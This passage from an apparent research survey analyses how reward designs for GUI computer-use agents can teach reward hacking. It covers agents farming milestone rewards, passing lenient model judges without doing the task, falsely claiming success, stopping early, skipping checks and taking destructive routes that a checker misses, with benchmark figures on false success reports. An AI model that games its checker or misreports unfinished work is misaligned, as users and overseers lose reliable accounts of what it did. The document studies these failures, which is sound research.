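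### New openings for reward hacking

Scoring more of the run also gives the agent more chances to earn reward without doing the task. Zheng and colleagues argue that, with ordinary process rewards, a model that scores each step may reward an action because it is executable, even if it achieves nothing. The agent can then settle into a pattern of useless actions.

A reward for every check would have this problem. An agent could reopen the same file ten times and collect ten rewards. ProgRM is better protected against such loops, because the increases in progress add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first:

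(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁) = p_T − p₀

If the agent goes back and forth between two screens, any gain in one direction cancels the loss in the other (ignoring discounting). Zhang and colleagues found that failures caused by useless repetition fell the most in agents trained with ProgRM.

The formula does not protect against a wrong estimate, however. In some runs, an agent that had to give an article a thumbs-up gave it a thumbs-down instead, and both the outcome reward model and the recipe-based ProgRM sometimes scored the result highly. On tasks that involve an action within an article, like this one, success fell from 84.31% after supervised fine-tuning to 78.43% with the outcome reward model and 82.35% with recipe-based ProgRM. It rose to 88.24% with the benchmark's own milestones. The quality of the progress labels thus mattered more here than whether the reward came at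 every step.

ADMIRE also makes mistakes when matching actions to milestones. On 500 human-labeled pairs, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.39% for GPT-4o, which was far slower. Requiring the agent to reach milestones in order prevents some false matches. But ADMIRE compares milestones with descriptions of actions, so a tap that the app ignored could still count as reaching a milestone.

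The weight of the milestone reward also matters. The larger model's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 39.7% with no milestone reward to 44.0% at a weight of 0.3, but declined at 0.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the intermediate rewards had begun to overshadow the task. This fits the concern that an agent can learn to collect milestones at the expense of finishing the task, though it is not direct evidence of reward hacking.

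### When several next actions are right

Another way to reward individual steps is to compare them with a recorded demonstration. The agent sees a screen from the recording, proposes an action, and earns a reward if the action matches the demonstrator's. This needs no live environment, but most screens allow more than one reasonable action. For example, the demonstrator may have saved a document through the menu, while the agent proposes a keyboard shortcut or scrolling up first to check a heading.

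Yang and colleagues call such a reward partially verifiable. If ã(s) is the demonstrated action on screen s, the reward for action a is

r̃(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise

When actions are rewarded for matching a recorded demonstration, a reward of 1 means that the action was valid, assuming the recording is correct, but a reward of 0 may mean either that it was wrong or only that it differed from the recording. An agent that checks the heading therefore earns 0 for that step if the demonstrator went straight to saving, even though the check would not have lowered an outcome reward if the agent had ample steps. If the demonstrator did check the heading, the agent is rewarded directly for doing the same, whether or not the check affects the final result.

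Matching the demonstrator more often doesn't necessarily make an agent better. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability J of completing a task of at most H steps satisfies

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

Here M is the probability of choosing the demonstrated action, and η is the probability of choosing another valid one, both averaged over the recorded screens. C measures how much the screens the agent reaches differ from the recorded ones, and equals 1 if the two have the same distribution. In a ten-step task with C = 1, M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the agent acts validly 98% of the time, and the formula guarantees at least 80% success. If training moves all the probability of the valid alternatives to the demonstrated action, M rises to 0.98 and η falls to 0. The reward goes up, but the guarantee is still 80%, and the agent has lost any checks that were among those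 alternatives.

GUI-Libra, the training method that Yang and colleagues propose, reduces the penalty for actions that don't match the demonstration. The reduction is largest on screens where few of the agent's attempts match, because a mismatch there is weaker evidence of an error. Yang and colleagues report that this adjustment can help but is sensitive to its settings.

GUI-Libra also penalizes the agent for moving far from the model it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence on a screen is at most ε, the probability of any action on that screen can change by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, an agent that checked a heading 30% of the time after imitation learning would still check it at least 20% of the time.

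The KL penalty protects habits that no reward measures, unlike ProgRM's progress estimates and ADMIRE's milestones. It works only if the agent learned the habit from demonstrations, and it preserves bad habits along with good ones. In practice it is a soft penalty with a small weight (0.001 or 0.005 in GUI-Libra), so it doesn't guarantee a fixed limit on how far the agent moves from the reference model. Many recent training methods, including ADMIRE, leave it out.

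The 8-billion-parameter version of GUI-Libra completed 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 30.4% for its base model. This gain includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning on 81,000 recorded steps. Before training, Yang and colleagues discarded any step from the supervised data that another model reproduced in fewer than three of ten attempts. This filter removes many labeling errors, but it could also remove careful steps, such as checks, that only some demonstrators took.

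## The view that faulty checkers are the main cause

A third view holds that the main cause is checkers that pass failed runs. When a checker passes a half-finished form, training reinforces the agent for stopping early, not checking its work and falsely reporting success. On this view, an outcome reward would do little harm if it measured the outcome correctly, and developers should fix the checker before they redesign the reward.

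Marta Sumyk and Oleksandr Kosovan set out the core of the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. They consider false positives, failed runs that the checker passes, particularly harmful because these reinforce incorrect behavior. False negatives, successful runs that the checker fails, mainly slow learning down.

### How many rewarded runs are failures

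Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 20% of its runs, and the checker passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Of 1,000 runs, 200 succeed and 800 fail. The checker passes 180 of the successes and 80 of the failures, so 80 of the 260 rewarded runs, or 31%, are failures. This share is much higher than the 10% false positive rate because there are four times as many failures as successes.

In general, if p is the true success rate, t the share of successes that the checker passes, and f the false positive rate, the share of rewarded runs that are failures is

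f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp)

The table gives this share for t = 90%.

| True success rate | f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 20% | f = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 68% | 81% | 89% |
| 20% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 80% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |

The problem is worst early in training and on hard tasks, and it shrinks as the agent improves if the false positive rate stays the same. But that rate can rise as the agent's failures change. Suppose all 80 failures that passed had the same flaw, an empty field that had scrolled off the screen, and the checker caught the other 720. After some training, 500 runs in 1,000 succeed, 400 fail in ways that the checker catches, and 100 have the off-screen flaw. The false positive rate has doubled to 20% although the checker hasn't changed, and 18% of rewarded runs are failures instead of the 10% expected at the old rate.

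Scripts make such errors too. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites results for rule-based checkers on AgentRewardBench, a set of web runs that people labeled as successes or failures. Of the runs the rules passed, 16.2% were failures. The rules rejected 44.1% of the true successes.

### Which errors teach a habit

If the checker's errors are random, they only weaken the training signal, and training still discourages failure overall. In the first example, a successful run earns 0.9 on average, a failed run earns 0.1, and the mean reward is 0.26. The average advantage is therefore +0.64 for successful runs and −0.16 for failed ones, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. So a large share of failures among the rewarded runs doesn't by itself mean that training teaches bad habits.

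Checker errors that depend on how the run failed are more dangerous, because training reinforces any kind of failure that the checker passes more often than it passes the average run. If the checker passes half of the runs that leave an off-screen field empty, and the mean reward is 0.26, these runs have an average advantage of +0.24 and the omission becomes more likely. Once the agent truly succeeds in 60% of its runs, the mean reward is 0.58, so the advantage falls to −0.08 and training starts to correct the omission.

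A failure that the checker always passes is worse, because training would favor it over doing the task. At the same mean reward of 0.58, its advantage is +0.42, compared with +0.32 for a real success that the checker passes 90% of the time.

A faulty checker also weakens an agent's incentive to check its own work. With a perfect checker, a success rate of 80% and a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step check raises the expected discounted reward if it rescues more than about 8 runs in 1,000. If the checker passes 90% of successes and 50% of failures, each rescued run raises the expected reward by only 0.4, so the check must rescue more than about 21 runs in 1,000. An agent could therefore learn to skip a useful check because the checker so often passes runs with the errors that the check would catch.

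### Correcting the reward for known error rates

The easiest fix leaves the checker unchanged and adjusts the reward for the checker's average error rates. Sumyk and Kosovan tried this with UI-TARS, a predecessor of UI-TARS-2. The model Qwen2-VL-7B judged each run from the final screenshot and the instruction. They assembled 7,560 tasks across macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them to compare the judge's verdicts with the true outcomes.

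From this comparison they estimated two numbers for each operating system: e₊, the share of successes that the judge failed, and e₋, the share of failures that it passed. If r̃ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), the corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

With both error rates at 10%, a pass earns 1.125 and a fail earns −0.125. A real success earns 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a real failure earns 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. The reward is correct on average as long as the error rates are accurate.

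Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents with PPO on the raw and the corrected rewards, using either one model for all three systems or a separate model for each. The table shows the percentage success rates on a benchmark for each system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model, raw reward | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
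| One model, corrected reward | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate models, raw reward | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate models, corrected reward | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The corrected reward did better in every comparison, but probably not because it protected the agent from false positives, since the formula treats true and false passes the same way. A failed run that the judge passes now earns 1.125, more than it did without the correction.

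For a model trained on one operating system, the correction scales and shifts every reward in the same way. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change does not affect policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, in expectation, though in practice the scale of the rewards can affect training stability. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction completely.

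In the single model for all three systems, the correction could at least change how much weight each system received. Yet that model gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points, while the separate models gained 1.4 to 8.5. The larger gains therefore probably came from the scale of the rewards or from chance differences between training runs.

The raw reward raised success on all three benchmarks, by 10.2 or 13.5 points on OSWorld, although Sumyk and Kosovan state in their conclusion that it slightly lowered performance there. Agents can evidently learn useful skills from a judge that sees only one screenshot, despite its errors. The comparison covers only success rates, so the agents may still have learned to make more false claims in the runs that failed.

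### Judging one screenshot at a time

Other researchers try to make the checker more accurate. Wan and colleagues first examined why model judges pass failed runs. They selected 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to determine the outcome, and always gave the judge that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while its recall rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size instead did not lower its performance. The content of the extra screenshots therefore made the judge more likely to pass failed runs.

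SeekJudge avoids this by dividing the work among four roles, all performed by one model with 9 billion parameters:

1. Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines of text.
2. Ground identifies the button or field that each action hit.
3. Seek reads the resulting timeline, picks a screenshot, and asks a specific question about it. It can do this for up to eight rounds before it reaches a verdict.
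4. Analyze answers each question from that one screenshot.

Seek then rates the whole run on several scales, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of success is. A small statistical model combines these ratings into a single score, S. SeekJudge also gives each step one of nine labels. Its instructions for labeling are to list the subgoals, confirm that the agent completed each one, and not accept the agent's claim that it is done as proof.

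A step that completes a subgoal has a value of +0.15, a wrong action −0.15, and a false claim −0.15. The reward for a run with N steps is

R = S + (2/N)(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

where sₖ is the value of step k. GRPO converts R into one advantage that all the steps share.

SeekJudge applies the false-claim label only when an agent reports an unfinished task as done and no earlier wrong action caused the failure. If the agent leaves out the calendar event's description and reports success, the report is a false claim. If it instead types the wrong date and then reports success, SeekJudge labels the typing as a wrong action and doesn't label the report as false.

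The penalty is also small, since a false claim in a ten-step run lowers R by 0.03. It can still matter when little else distinguishes the runs. Suppose eight runs all fail with the same S and differ only in their last step. Four end with a false claim, and four honestly admit failure. SeekJudge labels the admissions neutral. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the difference of 0.03 into advantages of −1 and +1. In a group that also contains successes, the same penalty would have little effect.

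Wan and colleagues tested a stronger version that also added each step's value to that step's reward, which lowers the reward for the false claim itself by a further 0.30. Compared with the standard version, the agents' success rates changed by −10.0 to +10.3 points across six settings, with no consistent gain. This version changed the rewards for all nine labels at once, so the success rates don't show the effect of penalizing false claims alone.

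### Passes that the scripts do not confirm

Wan and colleagues also provide the best experimental evidence that training with a poor checker can give an agent unwanted behaviors. They trained the same models on the same OSWorld tasks with four rewards: OSWorld's own scripts, SeekJudge, and two earlier model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. During training, both the judge and the scripts evaluated every run. If an agent learns to pass the judge's check without doing the task, the judge's pass rate should rise faster than the scripts'.

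The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three groups of tasks. The first three columns of figures are in percentage points, and the last is the success rate on held-out tasks, measured by the scripts.

| Reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in scripts' pass rate | Judge's minus scripts' pass rate at the end | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 30.2% |
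| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

The agent trained with CUAJudge improved greatly on CUAJudge's scores, but only about a sixth of that improvement showed up on the scripts' scores. CUAJudge was 7.4 points stricter than the scripts at the start of training and far more lenient by the end, when at least 17.7% of all runs passed CUAJudge but failed the scripts. Because only the reward differed, this is strong evidence that the choice of checker affected what the agent learned.

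Some of these passes may have been correct. In a separate set of about 1,000 runs, another model judge and the scripts disagreed on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48. But script errors are unlikely to explain why the gap grew so much with CUAJudge and so little with SeekJudge on the same tasks. The pass rates don't show whether the extra passes came from early stops, false claims or other kinds of failure.

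SeekJudge reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. At the end, at least 12.4% of its agent's runs still passed the judge but failed the scripts. On Wan and colleagues' human-labeled benchmark of deliberately difficult cases, 31.4% of the runs that SeekJudge passed were failures. Of the runs passed by a human expert who saw the same screenshots and actions, 19.7% were failures, so some of SeekJudge's errors may come from the evidence rather than the judge.

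The OS-Themis result complicates the claim that false positives matter most. Of the three model judges, OS-Themis produced the smallest unconfirmed gains, yet its agent did about as badly on held-out tasks as the one trained with CUAJudge. OS-Themis passed far fewer runs than the scripts did, so it probably failed to reward many successful runs. In addition to reinforcing bad habits, a checker can therefore keep good ones from forming if it is too strict.

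Averaged over both models and all three groups of tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher than those trained with the scripts, with a standard error of 1.15. Closer agreement with the scripts can't alone explain this advantage, since the scripts also graded the tests. SeekJudge's graded scores may have helped the agents learn from partial successes.

### A reward agent that looks for evidence

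If an agent changes a setting and closes the window without saving, the screenshots may look the same as those of a successful run. To catch such failures, the checker in *VeriCUA* can also inspect the software itself. It has two parts, a Judge and a Probe:

1. The Judge receives the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
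2. If any condition is violated, the run fails. If all are satisfied, it passes.
3. Otherwise, the Probe, which is itself a GUI agent, operates the live software to look for evidence on the unresolved conditions. Its instructions forbid it to change anything.
4. The Judge updates the conditions and decides again. It can send the Probe out at most twice, for up to 15 steps each time.

One task was to disable a feature called Presenter Console. The trained Judge directed the Probe to Tools and then Options, and the Probe found the setting in two steps. A Judge without this training gave the Probe only the condition, and the Probe took nine steps without finding the setting.

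The researchers trained the Judge with reinforcement learning, using OSWorld's scripts to check its verdicts. A correct verdict received a reward of 1.0 without the Probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without the Probe and −0.3 with it, and an unresolved one received −1.0.

These numbers determine when looking for evidence pays off. If the Judge is right with probability q without the Probe, its expected reward for deciding at once is

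q − 0.7(1 − q) = 1.7q − 0.7

Even a Probe that always led to the right verdict would earn a reward of only 0.7, so the Judge should decide at once whenever q is above about 82%. The checker faces the same kind of trade-off as the agents it judges, because checking lowers the reward and is worthwhile only when an error is likely enough.

On a test set of OSWorld runs, the trained Judge agreed with the scripts 82.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the same model before training. Without access to the Probe, the trained Judge's agreement fell to 74.1%. But when the researchers used the checker to train an agent, the Judge tried to send out the Probe in only 4.28% of its decisions, so most rewards in that experiment still depended on screenshots.

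During the agent's training, VeriCUA's verdicts matched the scripts 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the untrained version. The false negative rate fell from 10.0% to 4.6%. The researchers don't give a false positive rate, but at least 13.6% of all runs must have been failures that VeriCUA passed, because missed successes can account for at most 4.6 points of the 18.6% disagreement with the scripts, and unresolved verdicts for 0.4. The higher agreement may have come mostly from recognizing more successes, which would speed up learning without doing much to stop unwanted behaviors.

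The agent trained with VeriCUA solved 47.1% of 280 OSWorld tasks at least once in four attempts, up from 43.9% before training. An agent trained with the untrained version of the checker solved 45.7%. The difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance. The measure also does not reflect false claims, because an agent that succeeds once and falsely reports success three times gets full credit for the task.

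The Judge is instructed not to treat an agent's "Done" or "Success" as evidence, which should stop an agent from earning reward for a confident but false claim of success.

### Reward scripts written without sight of the setup

Writing a checker for every task takes experts a lot of time, so Wang and colleagues had coding models write them for CUA-Gym, which contains 32,112 training tasks. A model that both builds a task and writes its checker may produce a checker that tests whether the model's own construction steps took place instead of whether the agent did the task.

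Wang and colleagues therefore split the job between two models. The Generator writes one script that prepares the starting state and another that produces a correctly finished state. The Discriminator, which writes the reward script, receives the task description and can inspect both states but can't read the Generator's code. A third model coordinates revisions for up to five rounds, stopping once the reward script gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state.

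This test covers only the starting and finished states, so a poor script can pass it. Suppose the task is to create a spreadsheet with a formatted sales table. The file exists only in the finished state, so a script that checks only whether the file exists scores both states correctly, but it would also give full marks to an empty spreadsheet.

To catch such cases, an automatic scan rejects reward scripts that contain forbidden patterns. These include giving credit just because a file exists, returning a fixed passing score without inspecting anything, setting a variable such as "chart_verified" to true without a check, and using a comment that assumes a result is correct instead of code that tests it.

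These patterns are defects in scripts that a model wrote. The scan removes them before any GUI agent trains on the task, so the list isn't evidence that trained agents found or exploited them. The list does show how an agent could receive reward for unfinished work without looking for a loophole. With the file-existence script, an agent that creates the spreadsheet and stops too early gets the same reward as one that fills it in.

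Accepted tasks then go through two more filters: a review by several models and attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate model judges the final screenshots of those attempts, and if its scores differ too much from the script's, the task goes back for revision. The two filters removed about 4,400 tasks. The attempts can expose a lenient script only if Claude fails in a way the script overlooks, so flaws that a less careful agent would reveal may remain.

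Wang and colleagues' smaller model scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, after imitation learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 62.1%. In three experiments with different numbers of tasks, the benchmark score rose along with the training reward, whereas the two diverged with CUAJudge. This suggests that the scripts measured something close to real success. But Wang and colleagues didn't train an agent on scripts written without the information barrier, so the results can't show how much the barrier contributed.

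### What a perfect final-state checker would miss

If faulty checkers are the main cause, better ones should make the unwanted behaviors less common. None of the four projects reports how often, before and after training, its agents checked their work, made false claims or asked for consent. The closest evidence is Wan and colleagues' comparison, which shows that a better judge can reduce unconfirmed passes. The other evidence on trained agents is almost entirely about success rates.

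CUA-Gym offers a partial test of this view, because its scripts were probably the most exact of the four checkers. Its agent's runs still became much shorter, so the pressure to save turns doesn't depend on the checker's mistakes. Despite this pressure, the agent usually looked at the results of its clicks. In 1,105 test runs after reinforcement learning, the larger model made 90.6% of its left clicks as the only action in a turn, so it received a new screenshot before acting again. This figure doesn't show whether the model also went back to review finished work.

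Even a checker that read the final state without error would miss how the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scripts can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. An agent might delete a worksheet and rebuild it when the user asked only for a new column title. If the result matches what a simple edit would have produced, the agent gets the same reward, even though it risked losing the user's data.

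For the same reason, a checker can't detect whether an agent reviewed its work. In CUA-Gym's simulated websites, the scripts compare the data before and after the run but ignore fields such as the time when someone last viewed a page, so that viewing a page doesn't count as a change. An agent that reopens its work and finds nothing wrong therefore leaves the same record as one that never looks. A more accurate checker can encourage agents to review their work only by penalizing the errors a review would have caught, which gives them no incentive to look for side effects that aren't scored.

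The final state of the software also does not include the agent's report. A perfect checker would fail every unfinished task, so it would at least stop rewarding false claims of success. But an agent that admitted it had not finished would still earn no more than one that falsely claimed it had.

A better final-state checker would have even less effect on whether an agent asks for consent. CUA-Gym's agent can ask the user for information or confirmation, but Wang and colleagues made this action available only during evaluation, not during reinforcement learning. The agent therefore had no opportunity to learn when to ask, however accurate the checking scripts were.

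## Whether trained agents stop before the work is done and checked

The UI-TARS-2 team interpreted its agent's shorter runs as a sign that it had learned to work more efficiently, but runs also get shorter when an agent skips checks or stops before finishing. Counting a GUI agent's verification steps and false reports before and after reinforcement learning would show which explanation is right, but no published study appears to have done this. The evidence comes instead from reward formulas, developers' remarks, agents trained by imitation, and agents that write code or control robots.

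An agent that gives up on a feasible task may admit it or falsely claim success. A run that reaches the step limit may end without a report.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots by writing code, recorded these endings separately. The table shows how failed attempts ended for three systems, one using OpenAI's Astra and two using Claude Opus. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

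| System | Honest report of failure | False claim of success | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 70.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| First Opus system | 36.8% | 34.2% | 29.0% |
| Second Opus system | 29.3% | 26.8% | 43.9% |

The second Opus system made fewer false claims than the first, but only because more of its attempts ended without a report. When reporting on a failed attempt, both Opus systems were honest 52% of the time and Astra 82%. In a GUI study, counting only false claims could make an agent look honest when it had only run out of steps.

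### A bonus for finishing quickly

To discourage agents from giving up early, Shi and colleagues made the reward depend on run length. For a run of L steps with a limit of T steps, the reward is

R = r_base · clip(e^(−λL), α_min, α_max) if the run passes

R = −β_max · (1 − L/T) if the run fails

The constant λ sets how fast the reward for success decays as the run gets longer, and the clip keeps the decay factor between a minimum and a maximum.

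Because of the decay, a useful check can lower the expected reward. Suppose λ is 0.05 (an illustrative value, since the published training settings don't include it) and a two-step check raises the success rate from 85% to 93%. The two extra steps multiply the reward for success by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Ignoring the failure penalty and the length factor that both versions share, the expected reward falls from 0.85 to 0.93 × 0.905 ≈ 0.84. The check would have to raise the success rate to about 94% to keep the expected reward from falling.

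The failure penalty can reverse this result. If runs take 12 steps without the check and 14 with it, the limit is 25 steps, and both r_base and β_max are 1, then the expected reward is

0.85 × 0.549 − 0.15 × 0.52 = 0.39 without the check

0.93 × 0.497 − 0.07 × 0.44 = 0.43 with the check

The check now increases the agent's expected reward, because it prevents failures that would have been penalized. In this example, it does so whenever β_max is more than about 0.1. So a length bonus need not eliminate checks that catch scored errors if the penalty for failure is large enough. When a check catches nothing the judge scores, its two extra steps still reduce the reward for each success by about 9.5%.

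The pressure to be quick is greatest on tasks that the agent has already mastered. Under a plain reward of 1 or 0, a group of four successful runs teaches the agent nothing. Suppose instead that the length bonus applies with λ = 0.05, and that two of the runs take 12 steps while the other two take 14 because they reopen the finished work to check it. The shorter runs earn about 0.55 and the longer ones about 0.50. GRPO turns this small gap into advantages of +1 and −1, so the update discourages the careful runs as strongly as it would discourage failed runs in a group where half passed.

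Shi and colleagues consider it a benefit of their design that the agent keeps learning from groups in which every run succeeds. They argue that shorter runs save the user effort and leave less room for errors to accumulate. That is a good reason to remove useless clicks, but the formula favors removing checks just as strongly.

### What the penalty for early failure teaches

With a limit of 25 steps, a run that fails at step 5 receives 0.8 of the maximum penalty, and a run that fails at step 25 receives none. (An appendix gives the limit as 15 steps, in which case a failure at step 5 receives two thirds of the maximum.) The penalty depends on when the run ended, not on what the agent reported.

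This can put honest agents at a disadvantage. The table shows a group of four runs on one task, again with λ = 0.05 and with r_base and β_max equal to 1. The judge correctly identifies both failures.

| Run | Ending | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success at step 12 | 0.55 | +0.86 |
| B | Success at step 12 | 0.55 | +0.86 |
| C | Honest report of failure at step 5 | −0.80 | −1.58 |
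| D | False claim of success at step 25 | 0.00 | −0.13 |

The update discourages run C about twelve times as strongly as run D. This is partly what the designers want, because runs A and B show that the task was possible and that the agent gave up too soon in run C. But an agent could also escape the penalty by taking aimless actions until the limit and then claiming success.

Giving up early is correct on an impossible task, and the penalty would be a mistake there. The agent in this project rarely learned from such tasks. Shi and colleagues tried to remove them before training, and kept 436 of the 1,251 tasks their system generated. They also discarded any group in which every run failed, so a remaining impossible task had no effect unless the judge wrongly passed a run.

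The filter tests each task in a simulation, in which a language model describes the phone's screens in text and the untrained agent attempts the task. A task enters the training set only if the agent ends the run with the status "success" within the step limit. Because the agent reports this status itself, a task could pass because the agent declared success too soon. Training without the filter lowered the success rate on AndroidWorld by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger.

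Filtering out hopeless tasks saves wasted effort, but the agent then gets almost no practice at recognizing them and never earns a reward for reporting that a task is hopeless.

The full reward raised success on AndroidWorld by 8.0 points for the smaller model and 13.3 for the larger, while a plain reward of 1 or 0 raised it by only 1.5 and 4.0. Most of the gain from training therefore depended on the reward formula. But the plain reward lacked both the length bonus and the penalty for early failure, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Without the penalty, agents trained with the plain reward may have given up too often, or the difference may have come from the extra learning on mastered tasks that the bonus provided. Shi and colleagues don't report how often the agents exited early or checked their work, which would decide between these explanations.

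### Failed runs ranked by how far they strayed

*Beyond Success and Failure* takes nearly the opposite approach to early stops. It builds on REAL, the outcome-based method that had cut successful runs to 9.13 steps. REAL trains the agent like a classifier, making passed runs more likely and failed runs less likely. The new method, LACL-GUI, changes how much weight each run gets.

For each failed run, LACL-GUI finds the shortest known success on the same task and compares the screenshots of the two runs step by step. The runs diverge at the first step where the similarity of the screenshots falls below a threshold, normally 0.85. If a failed run has L steps and matches the success for the first d of them, its error length is

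E = L − d + 1

Training suppresses runs with a larger E more strongly. The researchers reason that an agent that goes wrong near the end has done most of the task correctly, so the update should discourage its good steps less.

Suppose one agent takes three correct steps, opens the wrong menu and wanders until step 50. Its error length, E, is 48. Another agent takes the same three steps and quits. Its screenshots never diverge from the successful run, so d equals L and E is 1, the lowest possible value. With the study's settings and all else equal, training suppresses the wandering run about four times as strongly as the one that quit. The method still discourages quitting relative to success, but its weakest penalty among failures goes to an agent that gives up while on the right path.

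LACL-GUI also gives more weight to shorter successful runs. Each extra step lowers a run's weight by about 3%, so a two-step check lowers it by about 6%. This effect is much milder than that of the length bonus in the earlier example, because a longer success never receives a negative advantage. The method also discards groups in which every run succeeds, so it never trains on a difference in length alone.

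On tasks that all the compared models failed, runs averaged 29.87 steps with REAL and 26.72 with LACL-GUI. The researchers interpret the drop as fewer pointless steps, which their formula is meant to reduce. But giving up sooner would also shorten runs, and the study doesn't count how often agents gave a final report or checked their work.

The success rate on OSWorld was 50.0%, compared with 47.3% for REAL and 47.2% for GRPO, a difference of about six tasks out of 222. The researchers used the same 222 tasks for training and testing, and chose the best checkpoint by its test score, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on new tasks.

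### Early stopping that came from imitation

The clearest measurements of early stopping after training come from an experiment that used no reinforcement learning. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-4B to use websites by imitating 3,128 short demonstrations and some variations on them. Each basic demonstration covered a single skill, such as filtering a list with a slider, and ended with a "done" step.

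On isolated skills, the agent's success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. On whole tasks, it began to stop much sooner.

| Benchmark | Median steps before | Median steps after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on websites held out of training | 18 | 9 | 38.7% | 39.2% |
| WebArena-Lite | 40 | 8 | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| WebVoyager | 80 | 9 | 45.5% | 32.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 100 | 14 | 17.9% | 8.6% |

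On WebVoyager, the trained agent could take at most 40 actions, compared with 100 for the untrained agent. Only 17% of the trained agent's runs reached the limit, so the lower limit explains little of the drop.

Some of the missing steps were not useful. The untrained agent reached the 40-action limit in 56% of its WebArena-Lite runs, which suggests that it was often stuck. On the held-out websites, runs became half as long with no loss of success. On the other three benchmarks, success fell along with run length, as would be expected if the agent had learned to finish after one or two skills when the task required several.

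Pham-Dinh and colleagues then repeated the training without the final "done" steps. The agent no longer stopped early, and on both the held-out websites and WebArena-Lite, 96% of runs used all 40 actions. But success did not rise significantly. It was 34.4% on the held-out websites, compared with 39.2% for the agent trained with those steps, and 22.5% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 20.3%. The agent also passed only 23.8% of tasks that required an answer, down from 34.9%.

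The trained agent did much better when an untrained copy of the model split each task into single skills and passed them to it one at a time. Success reached 58.1% on the held-out websites and 36.4% on WebArena-Lite. The agent's main problem was that it could not chain its skills together, and this caused its early stops.

This experiment can't show what outcome rewards do, but it affects how to interpret other results, because an agent that has imitated short demonstrations may already stop too early when reinforcement learning begins. The experiment also suggests that a penalty for early failure could make an agent take more steps without making it more capable. Shi and colleagues' formula penalizes a failed attempt less if the agent continues to the step limit, whether or not it uses the extra steps well.

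### Agents that fail to stop

Agents can also carry on after the task is complete. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in physical or simulated spaces and have to report when they have reached their goal. InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. In most of its remaining steps, it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four episodes.

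A GUI agent can do damage by continuing to act after its task is done. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tested the agent Holo3-35B-A3B on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, where the task was to order a basic logo and stop. The agent usually placed the right order, but sometimes it then failed to recognize that it had and placed another.

The training method meant to correct this had two parts. One was a GRPO reward, which scored each step and gave 0 to any action after the order was complete. The other made the agent imitate the "done" action recommended by a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reward alone did not teach the agent to stop, because the agent never tried stopping on the relevant screens, which left reinforcement learning with no good example to reinforce. On average, the agent gave each token of the "done" action a probability of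 about one in 800,000.

With the imitation part included, the agent stopped on 97% of held-out screens where Claude judged the order complete. This rate covers only screens where stopping was right, so it would not show whether the agent had also begun to stop too soon. Sahu and Pandey suggest guarding against early stopping by having the software accept a "done" action only after the second model confirms that the task is complete.

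The same limit applies to honest reports of failure. If an agent almost never reports failure, even a reward for honesty will have almost nothing to reinforce. Developers often make this more likely during imitation training by keeping only demonstrations that passed the checker, which removes most examples of an agent admitting that it could not do the task.

Agents that take unnecessary steps are slow and expensive, so some researchers recommend stronger pressure to finish. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), a benchmark for agents on several platforms, proposes that reinforcement learning penalize every superfluous action and that agents finish as soon as they detect that all goals are met. Most checks find no error, and these look superfluous in hindsight because they change nothing. The penalty would therefore discourage checks unless the developers exempted them. The benchmark also proposes that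 the agent regularly estimate which subgoals remain. This is safer because the agent can do it in its reasoning without taking an action.

### Whether the missing checks were needed

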